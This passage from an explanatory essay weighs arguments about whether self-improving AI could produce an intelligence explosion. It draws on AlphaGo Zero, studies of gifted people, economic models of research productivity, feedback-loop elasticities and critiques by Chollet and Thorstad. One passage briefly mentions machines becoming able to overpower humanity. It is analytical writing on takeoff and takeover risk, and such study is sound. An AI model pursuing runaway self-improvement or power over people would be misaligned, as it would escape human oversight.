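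### What AlphaGo Zero showed

Yudkowsky's other main counter-case was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. David Silver and colleagues described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), two months before Yudkowsky wrote. People have studied Go for more than two thousand years, and nobody becomes a master without learning from earlier players. The first version of AlphaGo started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, knew only the rules and learned everything else by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

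This refutes the general claims that a problem-solver always needs a field's accumulated culture in order to surpass it, and that the best human performance shows roughly what is possible. Yudkowsky concludes that an "AGI Zero" might overtake people at reasoning and science in the same way, unless someone can explain what makes those cases different.

One difference is that Go can run inside a computer. Its rules are short and exact, so the program had a perfect copy of its environment. Each game ended in a definite win or loss, and playing one took very little computing. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, and AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times that many in three days. DeepMind had therefore sped up the surroundings along with the brain, which Chollet says is necessary and which was easy to do in Go.

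AlphaGo Zero's method would be hard to apply to a drug trial, because nobody has an exact simulator of the human body and patients take months to respond. Many kinds of work fall between Go and medicine. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests in moments, and Noahpinion reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Noahpinion also quotes the writer Clifford Sosin, who thinks that a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but needs contact with reality to produce new ones. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence about fields where checking an answer is quick and reliable, but weak evidence about other fields.

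Yudkowsky also used a chess game to answer Chollet's point that it takes a civilisation to build AI. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with advice from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly human brains combine. It is only one game, but it illustrates that a thousand brains together needn't be a thousand times as capable as one.

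### Very clever people who solve no great problem

Chollet's most direct evidence was that people with extremely high IQs do not run the world or solve its outstanding problems. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, an extract from his 2019 interview, he says that many people alive today are probably as clever as Einstein but will never show it. He says Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met the right problem at the right time, and that he would otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

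Einstein was a patent clerk with no laboratory or university post in 1905, when he published special relativity and his explanation of the photoelectric effect. His unpromising job did not stop him, but his surroundings still mattered. He had a physics degree and access to journals, and physics at the time had several deep problems ready to be solved.

Most people with exceptional minds do lead fairly ordinary lives. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with much of Chollet's essay in a blog post, but he accepts that intelligence alone rarely explains the influence of individuals. He gives the example of William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs. Individual stories can't show what usually happens, but some studies have followed large groups.

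The longest-running of these studies is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971. It identified American children of about 13 who scored in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning on the SAT, a university entrance test that most people sit at 17. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell (2014) followed up 1,650 of them four decades later. The participants had together published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books and held 681 patents, and 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. These figures are many times higher than for the general population. But about 96 percent did not have tenure at such a university, which is the result Chollet noticed.

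Chollet's claim was about very clever people, so differences within the top 1 percent are a better test. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tracked 1,586 participants for more than 25 years and grouped them by their highest degree. Within each group, those who scored higher at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Scores at 13 partly reflect schools and parents as well as brains, but if brains had stopped being a limit at that level, the pattern should have been weaker or absent.

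In *Invisible Geniuses*, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) measured both ability and surroundings. They followed about 4,700 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians from each country. Each additional point on the 42-point exam was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.5 percent more citations later in life. But contestants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score.

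At 2.6 percent a point, the shortfall in publications is as large as the difference about 16 points would make. Growing up in a poor country was a serious handicap even for someone among the best young mathematicians in the world. The handicap may have been larger than this estimate, because a teenager who reaches the same score with less coaching is probably more talented. But higher scores still went with more publications, even among people almost anyone would call very clever. Mathematics needs little equipment, so brains may matter more there than in a laboratory science.

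The economist Alex Bell and four co-authors (2019) found an even larger role for surroundings in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* They linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children whose parents were in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Math scores at about age eight explained less than a third of that gap. High scorers were much more likely to become inventors, but mainly if their families were well off.

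Contact with inventors also seemed to matter. Children who grew up in places with many inventors in one field of technology were more likely to patent in that field. Differences in general ability between towns are unlikely to explain this pattern, which suggests that what the children saw around them influenced them. Bell and his co-authors calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families.

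These studies support Chollet's view that better surroundings would allow many more people to make discoveries, which is what he meant by unrecognised Einsteins. They contradict his view that brains no longer matter for people who are already very clever. The inventor data seem to fit Kremer's O-ring model best, since talent seems to add more when the surroundings are good. But they would also fit a world where each person has a single bottleneck, talent for some and opportunity for others, because population averages would then show both effects.

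### Why human differences say little about other minds

Even a perfect study of human talent would cover only a small range of intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. He calls humanity a "tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds and gives a genetic reason why human minds are so similar. If a new mental ability needed ten separate genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination reliably. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species, and people differ mostly in how well the same machinery works.

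John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of his time, did not take over the world, but we would expect that whether a far better mind could achieve little more than he did or a great deal more. As with the CES formula, we can infer almost nothing about the effect of very large differences from the effect of small ones.

The same reasoning counts against confidence that a superhuman mind would be enormously powerful. A few extra Olympiad points go with noticeably more discoveries, but nobody in the data scored above 42, so the data can't show what a thousand extra points would do. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but comparing the two species doesn't show how much a larger brain adds to achievement, because it is a single case and people also differ from chimpanzees in their hands, speech, life span and culture.

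Artificial minds may not even lie further along the same scale as human minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and to make surprising mistakes even where it excels. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single IQ score is informative about a person. An AI system with the same score might lack abilities that nearly everyone with that score has.

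Yudkowsky argues from the speed of minds rather than their quality. He guesses that if AI researchers' minds ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress in AI might speed up by a factor of only 50. He also guesses that making today's computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. If brains were "never a significant bottleneck", as Chollet wrote, the first factor should be close to 1. Yudkowsky's guesses show that someone can believe in severe bottlenecks and still expect a very large gain. Barak likewise thinks that simulating a population of average people would speed up science, if there were more of them and they ran faster.

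### Chollet's position since 2024

Chollet no longer says that general intelligence does not exist. In a June 2024 interview with Patel, *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said that humans "have general intelligence", which he defined as the ability to master any new skill quickly from very little data. He contrasted it with skill, which a system can accumulate by memorising more examples. The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because "general" meant equally good at every conceivable problem in 2017 and able to learn things that nobody had prepared for in 2024. But with the newer definition Chollet concedes most of what Yudkowsky had argued about coins, and he describes intelligence as something that an individual has, apart from any particular body or problem.

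Chollet's argument changed more in posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes. He described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Raising it, he wrote, is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, and past some point further rounding hardly matters. He conceded that clever people are not quite at the bound. He also accepted that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thought people could get most of these from external tools.

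In 2017, Chollet expected little from a better brain because its surroundings would hold it back, whereas in 2026 his reason was that brains can't get much better. Either argument could be right even if the other were wrong. The newer one has the advantage of not depending on what high-IQ people achieve. But it needs evidence that people are close to the upper limit of intelligence, and comparing people with one another can't provide that either.

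In the blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell uses the no-free-lunch theorem against Chollet. If no method is best for every problem, the human mind can be close to optimal only for the problems that shaped it. Towell also doubts that tools make up for a small working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may never notice a pattern that involves all of them. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded after people with supercomputers had struggled for decades. It is a good example of a limit that tools had not removed, but AlphaFold also needed its surroundings, because it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century measuring.

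Towell grants that people are close to the limit on learning from few examples, citing the gap between people and AI systems on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test this ability. That gap has closed on the original version of ARC. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85 percent, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A high score does not by itself show that a model learns from few examples as well as people do, because Chollet's ratio also depends on how much data and prior practice the model needed to reach that score.

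Smith is more sympathetic to the idea of a bound but thinks that machines could go far beyond people without being much more intelligent. He argues that groups of people with tools can't match such machines, because each person has to grasp a pattern and then condense it into words for the next person. He gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines. Its know-how is spread over many employees who could not write it all down. Smith thinks an AI system with enough sensors might collect such knowledge in one place. He also suspects that some laws of nature are too complicated for any person to state but that a machine could still use them.

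Chollet's own research also relies on accumulation. The Decoder describes his plan for a system that solves problems by combining reusable pieces of program and stores the new pieces it discovers, so that it gets better at solving later problems. Such a system would have its own stock of knowledge, like the one Henrich finds in human culture, and this would be one more component the system could improve.

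## When self-improvement compounds and when it slows

In a feedback loop, an improved system helps to make the next improvement, so gains can build on one another. How strongly they do so depends on the exponent *r* in the growth equation given earlier, in which capability, *A*, increases at a rate of *k* × *A*^*r*. If capability starts at 1, its level after time *t* is

*A* = (1 + (1 − *r*) × *k* × *t*)^(1/(1 − *r*))

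unless *r* is exactly 1, in which case it is *e*^(*kt*). In the table below, capability begins by growing at 10 percent a year whatever the value of *r*.

| *r* | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |

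Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, and when *r* is 0.9, it takes about 7 percent longer. When *r* is 1, all doublings take the same time, so growth is exponential. When *r* is 1.1, each doubling is about 7 percent shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years.

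When *r* is between 0 and 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but the amount added each year keeps rising. With *r* at 0.9, capability grows roughly with the tenth power of time. A rise of about a thousandfold takes 50 years when *r* is 1.1, 69 years when it is 1, 100 years when it is 0.9, and 620 years when it is 0.5. Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress would therefore be true at 0.9, but it would give little reassurance to anyone worried about a thousandfold improvement.

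### Why steady progress needs more researchers

Economists have long used equations like this one to describe research, because old ideas help people find new ones. Around 1990, Paul Romer and others built models in which the growth rate of knowledge was proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers had grown exponentially while economic growth rates had stayed flat. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993 without a matching rise in growth.

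Jones proposed a different model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). A simple version appears in Jones (1998), in *Growth*:

Rate at which new ideas arrive = δ × *L* × *A*^φ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect present research. It is positive if they make researchers more productive and negative if they use up the easy discoveries. Romer's model sets φ at 1, while Jones assumed a lower value. If the number of researchers is fixed, this is the earlier power-law equation with φ in place of *r*.

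Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas, δ × *L* / *A*^(1 − φ). As ideas accumulate, the denominator rises, so the number of researchers has to rise equally fast to keep growth steady. If the number of researchers grows by *n* percent a year, ideas eventually grow by *n*/(1 − φ) percent a year. If φ is 0.5, for example, 2 percent annual growth in researchers sustains 4 percent annual growth in ideas. If the number of researchers then stops rising, ideas keep accumulating, but their growth rate falls towards zero.

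In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether research becomes less productive in this sense by dividing a field's growth rate by the research effort behind it. For the whole American economy, they measured effort as spending on research and other intellectual products, adjusted for the wages of highly educated workers. Effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by a little under half, so growth per unit of effort was down by a factor of 41. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that research effort therefore has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

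Research productivity can appear to fall across a whole economy when researchers are spreading out over more products and their productivity on each one hasn't changed. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop seeds and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they sampled.

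The essay *Draft for comment* argues that readers outside economics often misunderstand the finding that ideas are getting harder to find, which does not by itself imply stagnation. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed *percentage* improvement, and they remark that a title about exponential growth getting harder to achieve might have been more accurate. Their evidence shows that φ, which measures how past discoveries affect research productivity, is below 1, so discoveries may still make later research easier.

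φ is much further below 1 in some cases than in others. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 6.8 percent. Jones's formula then gives 1 − φ = 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. For the American economy, research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year. If productivity grew by about 1.5 percent, φ is about −1.9. Both estimates are rough and assume that twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. But they suggest that a feedback loop could be strong enough to accelerate growth in chip design and still be far too weak to do so in the economy as a whole.

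### Exponential growth that depends on outside inputs

Chip density doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, even though φ was below 1. The industry kept the trend going by employing more and more people. An exponential trend therefore doesn't prove that a system's own feedback can sustain it.

Suppose that an AI developer doubles its research staff every year and that φ is 0.6. Once growth has settled down, its algorithms improve by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, each year. If it then stops hiring, the algorithms improve 3.7-fold in the next year, 2.4-fold in the year after that and only 1.3-fold in the tenth year. A second developer with a fixed staff and a φ of 1 could have shown the same 5.7-fold trend from the start, and its trend would continue, so past progress alone is not enough to distinguish the two developers.

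Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as growth that speeds up while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed.

### Adding up the feedback loops

In Jones's model, better ideas do not create more researchers. For most of human history they did in effect, because better technology could feed a larger population, with more people to come up with ideas. That link has weakened in modern times: a discovery about chips might raise a chip designer's output, but it doesn't produce another chip designer. AI could restore the link. If better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems do research, progress in algorithms increases the effort that goes into improving them.

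Cunningham and colleagues represent the process as a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to the quantities it influences. The diagram starts with *algorithmic efficiency*, which is high when an AI developer needs little computing power to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Two paths lead from algorithmic efficiency back to the rate at which it improves:

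- The *self-loop* is direct. Existing algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, as φ does in Jones's model.
- The *core loop* goes through capability. Better algorithms raise AI capability, and more capable AI finds improvements faster.

The total strength of the feedback is the product of the elasticities along each path, summed over all paths. If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises even without an increase in outside inputs. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls. The total corresponds to *r* in the power-law equation, except that it can change as the system grows.

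In an invented example, the self-loop has a strength of 0.4. A 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 1.4 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent, so the core loop has a strength of 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Together the two loops have a strength of 1.1, which is enough to make growth accelerate, although neither loop could do so alone.

Multiplying along the path also removes much of the difficulty of choosing a scale for intelligence. Suppose we measure capability by the square of the original number. A 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency then raises measured capability by 2.8 percent instead of 1.4, but a 1 percent rise in measured capability speeds up research by only 0.25 percent instead of 0.5. The product is still 0.7, so people can agree about whether the loop accelerates even if they measure intelligence differently.

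### How a bottleneck weakens the loop

The invented total of 1.1 will not last if research also needs something AI cannot supply. Suppose capability and computing power for experiments combine in a CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and computing power is fixed. Once capability has risen sixfold, a further 1 percent increase in capability speeds up research by only 0.14 percent. The core loop has then weakened from 0.7 to 0.2, and the total has fallen from 1.1 to 0.6. If the total stayed at 0.6, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

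In this example, acceleration ends well before that point, because the total falls to 1 once capability has risen by a third. If σ is 0.9 instead, growth keeps accelerating until capability has risen 13-fold, and the core loop doesn't weaken to 0.2 until capability has risen about ten-million-fold. The bottleneck in both cases is the same fixed supply of computing power. Chollet was right that such a bottleneck weakens the loop, but capability could grow very little or enormously first.

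Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and give two reasons to expect one. First, AI may speed up work on some algorithms and not others. If training a model requires two processes whose compute needs add together, nearly eliminating the compute used by one still leaves the compute used by the other, as in Amdahl's law. Second, some algorithms have little room for improvement. Code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential can at most double in efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

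An acceleration could also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. The core loop needs AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, but they don't have to be equally good at running a hospital or a building site. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improved at an ordinary pace. These systems might eventually discover better ways of learning everything else, but the condition on the core loop doesn't guarantee it.

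Other feedback can strengthen a weakened loop. More capable AI earns money that its developers can spend on chips and data. Once several quantities accumulate like this, the paths no longer simply add up. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the core loop contributes its strength divided by 1 minus the self-loop, and the economic loops add their own terms. Growth accelerates if the sum is above 1. In the bottlenecked example, the core loop contributes 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.67. They would also work more slowly, because people have to sell the product and build the chips. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for 2026 puts the core feedback below the threshold but rising.

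### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the most detailed philosophical case that growth will slow. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will accelerate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim and its defenders have not produced the strong evidence it needs, though he does not claim it is physically impossible.

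Thorstad is arguing against claims of extreme growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad stresses that accelerating growth must be *sustained* to have such effects, and compares it with population growth. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but the projections he cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion. In the discussion below Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, one reader objected that a few days of explosive growth might be enough. The reply was that growth which soon stops produces something impressive but hardly a break in history.

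Thorstad's first point about growth is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites Bloom and colleagues, and adds that American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. He argues that this is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers will face it too. He also argues that even a slight decline in productivity will become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

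The arithmetic supports him only over very long stretches of growth. When *r* is 0.9, doubling capability takes twice as long after ten doublings as it did at the start, and by then capability has grown about a thousandfold. After 100 doublings, the next one takes about a thousand times as long as the first. Slightly diminishing returns would therefore rule out an endless explosion but do little to prevent a thousandfold gain.

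A more basic reply is that rising difficulty slows growth only if research output rises more slowly than difficulty does. In the invented example with a self-loop of 0.4, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one 52 percent harder. If the core loop is 0.7, each doubling also raises research output by 62 percent, so the next doubling arrives sooner. If the core loop is 0.2, output rises by only 15 percent and the next doubling takes longer. Thorstad's fishing argument is about the self-loop alone, so it can't show that growth will slow without an estimate of the core loop.

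Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on AI trends, made a similar objection when *Summary* (Harris, 2024) presented the paper to an online forum. He said that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even with strongly diminishing returns, if AI can do most economically useful tasks and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can overcome them by assuming faster growth elsewhere. His point was that somebody has to justify that assumption. This seems right, and the two now disagree mainly about how strong the evidence is that AI can replace human researchers.

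They were also defending claims of different strength. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, suggested using "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26 percent a year. Harris thought rapid economic growth was a much weaker claim than machines becoming able to overpower humanity. Evidence for such growth would not answer most of Thorstad's doubts about godlike machines, but the growth would still far exceed anything rich countries have experienced.

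### Thorstad's bottleneck argument

Thorstad argues that "just one bottleneck is enough to slow growth". He gives the example of Amdahl's law, under which an algorithm can become at most ten times faster if only nine-tenths of its processes can be sped up. He adds that better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and that nobody should expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

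In summarizing his case, however, Thorstad makes the much stronger claim that a single bottleneck would be enough to *halt* an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck that lowers the total elasticity from 1.5 to 1.2 slows growth but leaves it accelerating. The acceleration ends only if the bottleneck brings the total below 1. Even then, capability keeps growing unless there is also a ceiling. The tenfold ceiling in Thorstad's example assumes that nobody ever improves or replaces the slow tenth.

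Two commenters on Harris's summary disputed this part of the argument. One, calebp, wrote that the inputs to AI progress are not independent bottlenecks. A developer short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more, and a developer short of good algorithms can train larger models. In terms of the CES formula, he was arguing that σ is fairly high. His examples show that some substitution is possible, but not that σ is above 1 or that it would stay high after a hundredfold imbalance.

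The other, RobertM, thought the argument proved too much, because bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play at chess and Go. He is right that we can infer little about how far a system can get just from the existence of bottlenecks. But chess and Go programs did not run the research that created them, so their success is not evidence of how strong a feedback loop through AI research would be.

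### Intelligence, hardware and Bostrom's doubling time

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities that drive it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

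This evidence depends on the scale more than Thorstad allows. Elo ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. A feedback loop depends on how much extra research an improved system can do, which the product of the elasticities measures on any scale. A system that needs a thousand times more computing power to become "slightly" more intelligent might still do far more research as a result. Whether it would is an open question that can't be settled using board game ratings.

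Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's use of history is stronger. Bostrom's equation divides the design effort put into a system by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, the self-loop has a strength of 1. Once AI systems supply the design effort themselves, in proportion to their power, the core loop adds another 1, and the total of 2 produces an explosion. But Bloom and colleagues showed that the effort behind better chips was rising throughout, so Bostrom had mistaken a trend that depended on outside inputs for one that sustained itself.

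With φ at 0.8 for chips, correcting the mistake lowers the total only from 2 to 1.8, which is still well above the threshold. Bostrom's conclusion depends far more on his other assumption, that a system twice as powerful does twice as much useful design work. If such a system did only a tenth more, the core loop would have a strength of about 0.14, the total would be 0.94, and there would be no explosion.

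## What happens when bottlenecks are removed one after another

Chollet argues in a 2017 essay, which MIRI quotes, that no complex real-world system can grow exponentially, following the rule *X*(*t* + 1) = *X*(*t*) × *a*, with *a* above 1. His reason is that when one part improves itself, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". This reason isn't enough, because we can invent a system that always has a bottleneck and still grows exponentially.

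### The weakest of ten parts

Suppose a system has ten parts, all at level 1, and performs only as well as its weakest part. This is the extreme case of the substitution formula, σ = 0, in which no part can substitute for another. In each step, engineers raise one of the weakest parts by 20 percent. After nine steps, one part is still at 1, so the system is too. The tenth step raises the system to 1.2.

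Every further ten steps add another 20 percent, an average of about 1.8 percent a step. After 380 steps the whole system has grown a thousandfold. A system with a single part would have grown that much in 38 steps. Growth with ten parts is ten times slower but still exponential. If the engineers take ten steps a year, the system follows the rule that Chollet rejected, with *a* equal to 1.2.

Growth continues because the engineers move to whichever part is weakest and because every part responds to their work. If they had improved only one part, the whole would have stayed at level 1, as Chollet would expect. It matters just as much that every part responds. Suppose the system also has an eleventh part that starts at level 10, well ahead of the others, but that the engineers can't speed up. The table shows the level of the whole if that part never improves, and if it improves by 3 percent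 a year on its own.

| Year | Ten parts only | Eleventh part fixed at 10 | Eleventh part improves 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 38 | 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 10 | 44 |
| 100 | 83 million | 10 | 192 |

The three systems grow identically for the first decade. In the system with a part that never improves, growth stops in the thirteenth year. In the system with a part that improves slowly, growth drops from 20 to 3 percent a year after about 15 years and stays there. Improving the other ten parts faster would only make that drop happen sooner. If the parts could partly replace one another but σ was still below 1, growth would fall more gradually, but still to 3 percent.

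The long-run growth rate therefore depends on the slowest part that the system can't do without.

### When changing one part spoils another

The example assumes that raising one part leaves the other nine alone. In a real machine, a more powerful engine may need a stronger frame and bigger brakes. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, studied what this kind of dependence does to progress. In their model, a technology has *n* components whose costs add up to the total cost. Changing a component affects *d* components, counting itself. Inventors work by trial and error:

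1. They pick a component at random.
2. They draw new random costs for it and for the other components it affects.
3. They keep the new design if those *d* components together cost less than before, and discard it otherwise.

Suppose each attempt to improve a single component produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, an attempt lowers it with probability *c*, and a successful attempt halves it on average. So as the cost falls, successes become rarer and each one saves less. After *t* attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*), so halving the cost takes about twice as many total attempts.

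When a change affects several components, their new costs have to come out low together. Halving the current costs makes a success 2^*d* times less likely. In the long run, cost falls in proportion to

*t*^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. It equals 1 when new costs are spread evenly, as in the table below.

| Components each change affects (*d*) | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost | Increase needed to cut the cost by 90% |
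|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

In the row for three components, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Manufacturing costs typically fall by about that much when cumulative production doubles. The exponent does not depend on the total number of components, *n*, so a machine with a thousand parts can eventually improve at the same rate as one with ten, provided that each change affects the same small number of parts.

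Bottlenecks appear when some components are harder to change than others. An inventor can improve a component by redesigning it or by redesigning another one that affects it, and the easiest option is the one that changes the fewest parts. The component whose easiest option changes the most parts limits the long-run rate of improvement. McNerney and colleagues call this number of parts the *design complexity*, and it replaces *d* in the formula. In their simulations of seven-part designs, costs fell more steadily when four components were equally bad than when there was a single worst component. With a single worst component, long stretches of little progress were followed by sudden drops in cost, so a plateau is weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

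In this model, cost can still fall exponentially over time if the number of attempts grows exponentially. With a design complexity of 3 and γ at 1, doubling the total number of attempts every year cuts the cost by about 21 percent a year. But if the technology itself has to supply the attempts, the number of attempts per year has to rise eightfold each time performance doubles (cost halves) just to keep growth exponential. This corresponds to a φ of −2 in Jones's equation for research. Tight coupling between components is therefore a much better reason to doubt runaway growth than the fact that bottlenecks move.

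The inventors in the model, however, guess at random and never learn from earlier attempts. McNerney and colleagues expect an intelligent designer to do better. They also note that people often improve a technology by changing which parts depend on which, while the model keeps those dependencies fixed. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this type leave out the exchange between science and technology. Both omissions matter for AI because the question is what happens when the designer improves.

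### Modules and coordination

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why complex systems tend to consist of modules. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Tempus has to assemble each watch in one go, and it falls apart if a phone call interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Hora finishes 90 percent of the units she starts, while Tempus finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts. Simon calculated that Tempus would take some 4,000 times as long per watch.

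Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when its parts interact strongly within each module but only weakly across modules. Engineers can then redesign one module without disturbing much else, which keeps *d* small. He argued that most complex systems in nature have this structure because systems without it would rarely have had time to evolve. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how nearly decomposable any particular system is.

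The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who co-wrote the model that McNerney and colleagues simplified, studied the other extreme with his NK model. It has *N* parts, each with two versions. A part's contribution depends on its own version and the versions of *K* other parts, and the model assigns a random number to each combination. When *K* is 0, improving the parts one at a time, in any order, leads to the best possible design.

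When every part depends on every other, changing one part changes how much every part contributes. A design with 20 parts then has, on average, about 50,000 *local peaks*, designs that no single change can improve. A designer who changes one part at a time will usually get stuck on such a peak after a few steps, well short of the best design, even though no part has reached its limit. To improve the design further, the designer has to change several parts at once, and most combinations of changes make the design worse.

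Chollet's essay makes a related claim, that "a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them". In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a 2019 clip from his podcast interview, he said that science has the same problem because researchers have to put more effort into keeping up with one another as their number grows. But adding researchers is different from making them smarter. Ten researchers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the group. Replacing ten researchers with ten cleverer ones still leaves 45 pairs, though they may have more to tell one another or need fewer words.

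Yudkowsky replied that if smarter parts were so hard to coordinate, humans should not be much smarter than chimpanzees. Organisations can also become more modular as they grow. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and each pair of teams has one point of contact, the number of pairs of people who need to communicate falls from 4,950 to 495. However, problems that involve several teams become harder to notice.

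### Processors and memory

Computer memory has lagged far behind processors in speed for more than thirty years, and a processor can only work on data that has arrived from memory. In *Hitting the Memory Wall*, Wulf and McKee (1994) assumed that processor speed was growing by 80 percent a year and the speed of DRAM, the usual type of main memory, by 7 percent.

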